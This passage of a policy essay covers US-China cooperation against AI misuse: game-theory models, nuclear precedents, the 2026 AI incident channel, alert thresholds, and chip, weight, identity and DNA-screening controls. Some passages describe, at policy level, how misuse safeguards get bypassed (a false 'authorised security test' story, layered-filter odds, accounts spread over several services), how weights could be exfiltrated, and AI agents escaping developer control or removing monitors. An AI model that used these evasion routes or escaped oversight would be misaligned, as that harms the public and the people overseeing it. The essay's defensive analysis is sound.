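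South Africa did not carry out the test, but it built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* notes that American intelligence had predicted in 1977 that other countries could delay the programme but not prevent it. Moscow's warning is still the most encouraging of these cases, because Moscow gave up little by sharing it, Washington could check it, and the governments with the most influence had their own reasons to act.

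### Giving a rival better locks

The United States also helped its rival, the Soviet Union, keep control of Soviet nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, the US began fitting its own nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. American officials shared the general idea with the Soviet Union. A Soviet weapon launched by a rogue officer could have destroyed an American city, so the US stood to gain if Moscow copied the locks, which would not make Soviet weapons more powerful.

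In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because the details might have revealed too much about how American weapons were designed. Pakistan later worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. Laboratories in rival countries would face both problems if they shared software for protecting AI model weights. They could more easily share general principles, such as limiting how many employees can copy a model, and each side could then build its own system.

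### Why each power would rather let the other act

Two powers can both want a threat removed and still fail to act. Suppose an attack by a third party would do 100 units of damage to each power and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Each power's expected damage is then 10 units a year.

If they act together, the chance falls to 5%. Each expects to lose 5 from attacks and pays 4 for its part in the action, for a total of 9, which is 1 less than if neither acts. If only one acts, the chance falls to 6%. The power that acts expects to lose 6 and pays 4, for a total of 10, the same as if neither acts. The other also expects to lose 6 but pays nothing, so it gains 4.

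| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A gains 0, B gains 4 |
| **A waits** | A gains 4, B gains 0 | Neither gains |

If B acts, A gains 4 by waiting but only 1 by acting too. If B waits, A gains nothing whatever it does. Neither A nor B ever does better by acting, so both may wait even though both would gain from acting together. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory example in which two players each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

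Repetition can change this. Suppose that the powers agree to act together every year, and that if either fails to do its part, neither acts again. A power that cheats gains 4 once and nothing afterwards. A power that keeps the agreement gains 1 every year. If it values each year's gain at a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping the agreement is worth

1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*),

which is at least 4 only when *d* is at least 0.75. A government may discount the future because it is impatient or because it expects the agreement to collapse. Even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it thought there was more than a 25% chance each year that a quarrel over something else would end the cooperation.

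The powers could also take turns. Their combined gain is 4 when one acts alone, compared with only 2 when both act, because the second power's action costs 4 but reduces total expected damage by only 2. If they alternate, each gains an average of 2 a year. Taking turns is also easier to sustain, because the power that acts is no worse off that year than if neither had acted, and it can expect a gain of 4 the next year. Even if acting alone cost 5, a power would take its turn as long as it valued a gain next year at least a quarter as much as the same gain this year.

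A linked concession works similarly. The bystander could give up 2 to provide the acting power with a benefit of 2, for example by easing a trade restriction. Each would then gain 2 overall. But the power that acts first has to trust the other to follow through, so they would do better to exchange the action and the concession in small steps.

None of this helps much if only one power is in danger. In the example, joint action reduces the chance of an attack by five percentage points and costs each participant 4, so a power benefits only if it would lose more than 80 in an attack. If one power would lose 100 and the other 50, the second would be 1.5 worse off for taking part. Cooperation is easier in the server case because the gang attacks banks in both countries. If it attacked only American banks, Washington would have to offer Beijing something in return for its help.

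### Why AI makes cooperation harder

Some of the conditions that helped the superpowers cooperate are missing with AI. The first joint operation against the gang might succeed, but the gang could load another copy of the model onto new servers. If the operation reduced the danger for only half a year, the average chance of attack over the year would be 7.5%. Each power would expect to lose 7.5 from an attack and spend 4 on the operation, which is 1.5 worse than doing nothing.

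Easily copied models also undermine the part of Coe and Vaynman's theory that depends on there being few holdouts. The superpowers could pressure a handful of states, but they cannot pursue everyone who might download a dangerous model. They could still reach an understanding about the few companies that release the most capable models.

In 1977 both superpowers' satellites could see South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari. A server running a dangerous model is harder to identify because it looks much like any other, so a government that receives a warning may have to rely on its rival's records. Those records might be incomplete or misleading, and providing more could expose the rival's sources. A server used to attack banks in both countries would be easier to verify than most threats, because the banks would have their own records of the attacks to compare.

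Cheating is harder to see as well. In the repeated example, a power that cheats gets away with it for one year. If detection takes two years, the cheating power gains 4 in both years, and *d* must be at least 0.87 instead of 0.75 for honesty to be worthwhile. Open release is an exception, since everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. By contrast, a government could claim that a secret leak was an accident.

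Governments will find it harder to make promises about AI because private companies own the most capable models. These companies may have commercial reasons to release them and may not accept their government's view of the danger. Khrushchev, by contrast, could stop Soviet help to China's bomb programme because the Soviet state controlled that help. Washington and Beijing would need legal powers over their own developers before either could promise much to the other. The United States used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models in 2026, which suggests that governments can find such powers when they want them.

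Both governments would also be tempted to protect companies and groups they favor. Beijing defends the firms that American agencies accuse of copying models, and Washington is unlikely to let China inspect leading American laboratories. A government may tolerate a criminal group because it has useful links to an intelligence service, or because it leaves the country's own citizens alone. But governments sometimes act against criminals they have tolerated, as Russia did when it arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil in 2022. The two powers will most easily agree to act against a group that attacks both of them and has no protector in either country.

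Competition among several powers also makes cooperation harder. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread more slowly when suppliers of nuclear technology form a cartel, and that cartels are harder to form when several great powers compete. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the US, China and Russia is already eroding the cooperation that supported nuclear nonproliferation. AI has more suppliers than nuclear technology had in the 1960s, and some of them give their models away.

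### Reasons for distrust on both sides

Americans who are sceptical of dealing with Beijing have evidence for their view. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Three years later US prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing such secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. If Beijing also sponsors hackers who use AI, as Anthropic believes, it may hesitate to share what it knows about how other hackers use AI.

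China has also stopped cooperating against shared threats because of unrelated disputes. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended cooperation on illegal drugs and cross-border crime. It resumed work on drugs after a summit in November 2023. In the example above, this kind of interruption makes a repeated agreement fail.

The same dealings over drugs suggest that agreement can be useful while it lasts. In 2019, after American requests, China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but traffickers adapted faster than the two governments did and turned to sending chemical ingredients to Mexico.

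Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American motives. In 1963 Washington wanted to stop China from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Beijing protested bitterly when Moscow joined the nonproliferation talks. Since 2022 the US has restricted China's access to advanced chips, with the declared aim of keeping a large lead in important technologies. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that an American proposal to delay open-weight models has the same purpose, especially since American companies that sell closed models would gain customers. The US has also abandoned agreements, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which it left in 2018 even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

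Cooperation is still possible despite each side's doubts, but its design should take them into account. Beijing would have more reason to accept a delay in open release if American companies gave Chinese maintainers of important software early access to closed models. Washington would have more reason to trust Chinese enforcement if Beijing acted against a company or group that it had previously protected. A public statement of shared concern is weaker evidence because it requires much less of either government. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 will be better evidence of either government's intentions once one of them has used it to report something embarrassing.

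Less burdensome measures also require less trust. If the burden of acting alone were 3 instead of 4 in the example, a power would gain 1 even when its rival did nothing. Closing the accounts of known criminals or protecting model weights from thieves may already be worthwhile without a rival's cooperation. A joint cyber operation requires much more trust, because each power must reveal something about its intelligence and rely on the other not to warn the target.

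## Setting up US-China channels for AI incidents and misuse

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. By mid-November they had not announced what counts as an incident, who would staff the line or what the recipient of a warning should do.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides held no second round before President Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

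When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The closest American statement to a joint antiproliferation policy is Bessent's remark that month about a "protocol" on non-state actors, but he was one official describing work still to be done. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also doubts there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, and expects to "roll out" American values and practices to the world.

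Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in the talks to a fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, which helped put accidents on the agenda alongside criminal misuse.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The officials in charge of tariffs are therefore also in charge of the AI talks for now. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence, after the trade business. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans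 proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, puts AI seventh of eight. The two sides set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is due to meet next in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

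In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He expected the next talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither topic.

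Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. A day later Bessent announced something more definite, an agreement that AI should not launch major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the Chinese readout nor the fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), mentions military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

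It is unconfirmed whether officials held the exchange due in November. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither the Chinese readouts nor Bessent's account calls this a session of the new dialogue or reports any progress on the incident channel. The known result from November is therefore a statement of principle about human control, which only the American side has applied to military operations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

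### Where the American and Chinese wording differs

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Misuse | Bessent's "protocol" on non-state actors | The two can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
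| Human control | No autonomous major military action | AI always under human control |
| Global rules | Dialogue must not lead to global governance | The UN should be the main channel |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results uses only "AI", and in the Chinese-language account of Shenzhen, only Trump says "super intelligence". The difference may be harmless, since the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, but an official who wanted to ignore a warning could argue that an ordinary open-weight model is not a super intelligence.

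The word "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. The word also usually refers to an accident or malfunction, and in the server case nothing malfunctions, because the model does exactly what the gang wants. The Chinese readout of the September summit, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, mentions misuse as a subject for cooperation, but the agreed wording on the channel does not. The two governments need to state that the channel covers deliberate misuse by non-state actors, or it will apply to rogue AI agents but not to the gang.

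The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman defended the UN's central role two days after the summit results appeared. The two governments don't need to settle this disagreement to set up a bilateral warning line, but it would start to matter once they wanted other countries to join.

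Lonergan regards the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. It doesn't limit either country's AI and includes no enforcement or verification. That makes it easier to accept, but either side can also stop using it without breaking a binding promise.

### How earlier channels failed

The best-known crisis line, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, was a response to a delay during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments installed the link the next year. They chose text because they thought leaders were more likely to misunderstand each other by voice. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link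 to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has worked well in a crisis. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan. For hours, the American ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official to take his call. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and stopped cooperation on drugs over a visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

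This is partly because Chinese officials rarely speak for their government before the leadership has settled its position. Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists object, on more principled grounds, that a dependable hotline encourages the US military to take risks with its ships and aircraft near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. This objection is weaker when the danger is a criminal gang, because answering the phone does not make an American patrol any safer.

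The hacking agreement Obama and Xi made in September 2015 is a closer precedent. Besides the promise on trade secrets, each government agreed to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how fast and how well each side had responded, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled. The Chinese side included the ministries of public security and state security, and the American side included the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Its written terms were much more complete than anything the two governments have published on AI.

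The agreement seemed to work for a while. The security company FireEye observed about 60 break-ins a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement, so Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American indictments of Chinese officers may explain much of it. Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

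The 2015 channel also showed that a reply can be hard to judge. Chinese police arrested people they blamed for stealing millions of personnel records from the US government, and Xinhua described the theft as an ordinary crime. American officials suspected the Chinese state and could not easily tell whether the police had arrested the right people.

A warning can also arrive without changing the other side's behavior. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send each other cyber warnings through the offices that already exchanged nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this route in October 2016 to protest against Russian interference in the American election. The message got through, but it had no effect.

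An AI channel could prevent some of these failures if governments authorise junior officials to answer, ask for evidence the recipient can check, and test the line outside crises. No design will keep a line open if a leader wants it closed. But the present arrangement makes a shutdown more likely than it has to be, because the AI talks belong to a trade process whose current truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The governments could keep Bessent and He as political sponsors, but give the line its own staff and promise in writing to keep it open during trade disputes.

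Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders (quoted in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). If he is right, the promised military memorandum could also help by providing a second route for messages when the first fails.

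### Competing designs

Kyle Chan's proposal from the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University calls for shared safety guidelines, exchange of information about threats, and an emergency line. Guidelines might stop a company from giving a gang access in the first place, threat information would help other companies recognise the gang, and the emergency line would be for an attack already under way. EconoTimes reports that Chan has since suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those.

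His Chinese respondents give reasons to keep the parts separate. Qi Haotian prefers small steps, which implies that a dispute over guidelines should not be able to shut down the emergency line. He also notes that some companies sit between governments and private actors. This makes it risky to limit alerts to "non-state" attackers, because the sender often won't know who is behind an attack. It would be better to define alerts by what is happening and leave the culprit's identity open. Zheng Lefeng worries about criminals moving to lightly regulated countries, which is a reason to write alerts in a form that a third state can also use.

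Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, has proposed monitoring AI agents in real time. Software can detect a dangerous action before anyone decides whether to report it, so the warning would not depend on a government's willingness to admit a mistake. Monitoring would suit agents run by large companies, which already log what their systems do. But each country would suspect the other's monitor of spying on its companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines can also remove the monitor or never install it, so the proposal would help much more against runaway agents than against the gang.

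Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, favours agreed red lines. These could build on a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where prominent Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. Duty officers could use lines like these to decide what to report. Using them to limit development would be harder, because the two governments would have to agree on tests. The governments could agree to call each other when a system crosses a line long before they agreed to stop building systems that might cross one.

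Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue for technical exchange only. Specialists can compare ways of testing models without revealing who attacked whom, and their meetings attract less attention when relations are bad. Any of the other designs would also have to start with technical exchange, because two governments that measure a model's abilities differently will misread each other's warnings. But technical exchange is too slow for emergencies, since researchers who meet twice a year cannot help a bank stop losses that are already under way.

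The United States and China could sensibly make technical exchange the permanent base of their cooperation, add a small emergency hotline, and use red lines only to define what should be reported on the hotline. Each country can begin continuous monitoring within its own borders, which requires no foreign access.

### What should trigger an alert

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a shared idea of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The following list would be a reasonable start. The deadlines are suggestions and run from the moment a government learns of the event.

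| Event | First alert | Reply with facts |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has escaped its developer's control and may reach the other country's computers | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Attackers are using AI against banks, hospitals, power or water in the other country | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Someone is selling or using stolen weights of a model with abilities on an agreed list | 24 hours | 3 days |
| Someone with links to the other country has seriously sought a model's help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 24 hours | 3 days |

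The third event is deliberately narrow because neither government will announce a theft of weights as soon as it discovers one. Doing so would tell its rival that a valuable copy is loose. Once criminals are selling the copy, the government has less to hide. The list excludes unauthorised distillation and chip smuggling because these are disputes between the two powers, and alerts about them would soon turn the line into a place for complaints.

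Too many alerts would be as damaging as too few. Suppose companies and agencies notice 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which 10 are serious. A rule that catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Duty officers would soon stop responding to them. Requiring a second, independent warning sign with the same accuracy would leave about 8 correct alerts and 2 or 3 false ones, but would miss one more serious event a year, on average. In practice, the two signs will rarely be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

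For attacks and suspected misuse, an alert should normally need two signs, such as records from two separate victims. Cases with only one sign could go into a weekly technical bulletin. An alert about an escaped agent should not need a second sign, because the developer knows the agent has escaped and waiting would only delay the alert.

The deadlines also depend on how soon companies tell their own governments. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cyber incident. A California law passed in 2025 gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. A one-hour international alert is of little use if the government first hears of the event two weeks later, so Washington would need a faster national rule for the events on the list.

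### Who answers and how fast

Each country needs one contact point that is staffed around the clock. In the United States, the State Department office that handles nuclear notifications already is, and it could pass messages to the cybersecurity agency CISA and the model testers at CAISI. In China, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, could do the technical work, and the Ministry of Public Security could handle criminal cases. Because so many Chinese bodies have an interest in AI, Beijing would have to choose one to receive messages and order the others to cooperate, which He Lifeng is senior enough to arrange.

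The desk should acknowledge every alert within 30 minutes. An acknowledgement would mean only that a person has read and understood the message. Both governments should authorise the duty officer in advance to send one, and to pass the technical details to the people who need them, without asking a minister. The need for this advance authorisation is the most useful lesson of the Hainan collision. The later reply could be as short as "we see the same activity", "we see nothing" or "we cannot answer".

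The two governments should also agree on what to do when a message goes unanswered. If the deadline passes without a reply, the sender may call a named senior official and keep protecting its own networks, but neither side should treat silence as an admission of guilt. A government that never answers will lose credibility anyway, and ministers would learn of missed deadlines through a review every six months, like the one in the 2015 agreement.

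### What an alert contains and what stays secret

An alert should give the recipient enough information to act on and to check. For a cyberattack, it should include the times, the network addresses of the attacking machines, the kind of organisation under attack, the model involved if the sender knows it, and how confident the sender is. If investigators have a copy of the model file, they can include its hash, a short string computed from the file. Identical files have the same hash, so the recipient can recognise a copy without receiving the model. The alert should end with one specific request, such as preserving records or checking whether local banks have seen the same addresses.

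The sender can leave out the victim's name, how it collected the information and what else it knows about the group. Brezhnev's warning about the Kalahari test site was useful without such details because the Americans could look for themselves.

The two sides should also leave unrepaired software flaws out of their alerts and report them to the software's maker first. Neither could safely assume that the other would use knowledge of a flaw only for defence. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and some Western analysts believe that state hackers benefit. The US government keeps some flaws secret for its own operations.

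The recipient of a message has to verify that it came from the other government, and then decide whether to believe it. Exchanging encryption keys in person and sending regular test messages would authenticate the sender. American and Soviet operators tested their link every hour, often with passages of literature. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so a voice call alone is not enough. The desks should confirm anything urgent in writing and by a second route, such as an embassy.

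The recipient of a message has to check its contents against evidence in its own country, because a cryptographic key can't prove that the message is true. If the recipient finds no supporting evidence, it should take only steps it can easily reverse, such as watching an address more closely.

Both sides should keep alerts confidential unless the sender agrees to publish them, and should not use an alert as the basis for sanctions or a public accusation against the sender. Without protection of this kind, lawyers on both sides would advise against ever reporting an accident. The promise cannot cover everything, because a government will want to stay free to use any independent evidence it finds of the same event, and will probably have to tell its citizens if an accident has harmed them.

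### The server case

Suppose at nine in the morning an American bank finds an intruder in its payment system and traces the connections to rented servers in a third country. By eleven, a second bank has reported the same addresses, and the speed and wording of the intruder's commands suggest an AI agent. CISA now has this evidence, but it does not know who the attackers are or that they have also attacked Chinese banks.

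The American desk may hesitate here because the second event on the list covers attacks on the *other* country, so a strict reading would not require Washington to send anything. The list should therefore also allow voluntary alerts when an attack on one country uses methods that would work equally well on the other. Washington has its own reason to send one, since Chinese banks may hold records it lacks.

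It sends the addresses and times at noon and asks whether Chinese banks have seen them. The Chinese desk acknowledges the message by half past twelve and passes the question to CNCERT. That evening Beijing replies that two of its banks have found the same addresses. One found them three days earlier and has recovered part of the agent's instructions. Both governments tell their banks to block the addresses. Investigators in both countries can now compare the attacks, and each has confirmed the other's warning from its own records.

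Each government then sends the third state the same facts and asks it to preserve the servers' contents and have the hosting company close the accounts. Matching requests from two rivals are harder to dismiss as a political manoeuvre than a request from one. If the third state agrees, its police may recover the model, the list of victims and perhaps the name of whoever paid for the servers.

The exchange could easily go worse. The Chinese banks might have hidden their losses from their own regulator, and Beijing would then truthfully answer that it sees nothing. Or someone in one of the two governments might protect the gang and warn it, and the gang would move to other servers. It would probably have moved anyway once the banks blocked its addresses, so the sender would have lost little by sending the alert. The loss would be greater if the alert had revealed a secret source inside the gang.

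Even if everyone cooperates, the gang can start again on new machines the same week, and the two desks will have to exchange the new addresses. The warnings would make each attack shorter and less profitable, but preventing the next one would require cutting off the gang's access to computing power or to the next model it wants to use.

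## Denying chips, model weights and model access

The gang in the server case needs machines and a capable model to start again. Governments and companies can make both harder to get without entering anyone's computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest plan for this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They want states to control chips, weights and hosted models much as they control the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They expect this to buy time for societies to strengthen their defences, not to prevent misuse forever. Their strategy also relies on rivals threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but the denial measures don't depend on those threats.

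### Tracking and licensing chips

Under the plan, a seller of advanced chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would watch them between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips instead of reselling them.

The chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer signals sent from several known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer than it is. A chip could switch itself off if it was in the wrong country or missed a regular authorisation. Manufacturers could add much of this through firmware, the code closest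 to the hardware, without redesigning the chip.

Licensing is practical because few companies can make such chips. It would hinder a government or large organisation that wanted to train its own model, but it would do little to stop the gang, which needs only a few chips and rents them. Well-known companies have already evaded the existing controls on a far larger scale. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes Chinese laboratories renting American computing power through intermediaries and carrying training data to sites in Southeast Asia. In February 2026 a senior US official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. If Washington cannot keep large numbers of chips from a company it is watching, it is unlikely to keep eight from a gang. Controls that reached the gang would require cloud companies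 to identify everyone who rents powerful machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China will do the same. But their own example of smuggling is a site in Singapore that reroutes American chips to China, so Beijing would probably see an American tracking system as part of the effort to hold it back. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in chips it sold there. More realistically, each power could license its own chip exports, record the buyers in third countries and refuse sales to the same list of criminal and terrorist groups, without needing to see inside the other's data centres.

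### Protecting weights from theft

A developer can protect weights by giving few employees access, monitoring those employees for unusual behaviour, and hiring testers to attempt a theft. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. Suppose the machines running one copy of a one-terabyte model send out 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer caps the connection at that rate, a thief would need about 290 days to extract all the weights. A thief who controlled the machines running many copies could extract different pieces in parallel, and an insider could lift the cap, so the developer would need other protections too.

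Hendrycks and colleagues aim to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who would publish them out of conviction. This aim suits cooperation, because both powers fear those thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to make weights safe from the best foreign intelligence services. They think this would take years and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. A state could therefore still steal a model and then lose it to criminals, as the US National Security Agency lost its hacking tools.

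Protecting model weights is the easiest measure to take in parallel, since each power benefits even if the other does nothing. Each government would set a minimum security standard for its own laboratories and have its own experts test them against it. The two governments could share general security principles, as the United States did with nuclear locks.

### Identifying the customers of hosted models

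Banks have to verify who their customers are, and AI companies could do the same before they unlock dangerous abilities. A virologist would show proof of employment and get answers that an anonymous user would not. Verification would also let the company ban a person instead of just an account.

Customers evade these checks through false identities and resellers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It lists signs that can expose such customers: what they ask, who they claim to be, where they connect from and how they behave over time. A developer sees all of this on its own service. But many customers reach the same models through cloud companies, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share their requests with the developer. Routing services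 can also present their own credentials in place of the customer's. If a customer spreads requests across several services, each service sees only some of them.

Cloud companies and resellers therefore have to take part, and governments may need to change privacy rules to let them warn one another. The United States and China could each require identification for access to models above an agreed level of cyber ability, without exchanging customer lists. When one company bans someone for attempted misuse, its government could pass on the evidence through the incident channel.

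### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check both the request and the answer. "Circuit breakers" can interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past these defences. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had found no method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities in its Fable 5 model, but it doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant.

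Safeguards work better with identity checks, which make it harder for an attacker to open many accounts. Three independent layers of safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous requests would let one in 1,000 through. If the company closes an account after ten attempts, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success with one account and about a 63% chance with 100. Real layers also share weaknesses. For example, the same false story about an authorised security test may get past all of them.

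The US and China could each have government experts attack their own companies' safeguards before release. Government experts need to do some of this testing because much knowledge about weapons is secret. The two governments would not share their test questions for the same reason, but they could share general results, such as which ways of disguising a harmful request get past safeguards.

### Conditions on open release

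Developers of open-weight models have to act before release, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international red line against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This is their best idea for cooperation, because it addresses a danger both powers face and would not restrict most open models.

Chinese companies would have to agree first, because they make the leading open-weight models, but American and European developers would have to follow the same rule. Otherwise customers would move to whichever company kept publishing. Some Chinese developers also believe in openness on principle. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

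The two governments could agree on a test, run it on their own companies' models and announce only whether each model passed. A developer whose model failed could still offer it as a hosted service, and could publish a version trained without the most dangerous biological data, so that users who bypassed its safeguards would find less dangerous knowledge. China would keep most of the benefit of open release. Because cyber abilities spread within months, failing the test for those could lead to a short delay and early warning to software maintainers.

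Hendrycks and colleagues would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license them. Liability would work badly here because an American victim could not easily collect damages from a Chinese developer, and after an open release it might be impossible to prove which model the attacker had used.

### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from published genetic data usually requires synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this screening mainly as a model for AI safeguards, but it deserves more attention in its own right because it works whichever AI model the customer used, including one that no government can recall.

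A customer can evade DNA screening by splitting an order between companies, finding one that does not screen, or buying a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could also redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software makers issued a fix, but it still missed a few.

Both powers have large DNA suppliers and could require all of them to screen orders, along with the makers of laboratory DNA synthesizers. Cryptographers and biologists at American, European and Chinese universities have already designed a system that checks an order without revealing it or publishing the list of dangerous sequences, so neither government would have to trust the other with its researchers' secrets. DNA screening would be a good place to begin because it also avoids the disputes over chips and copied models.

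### Who got access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

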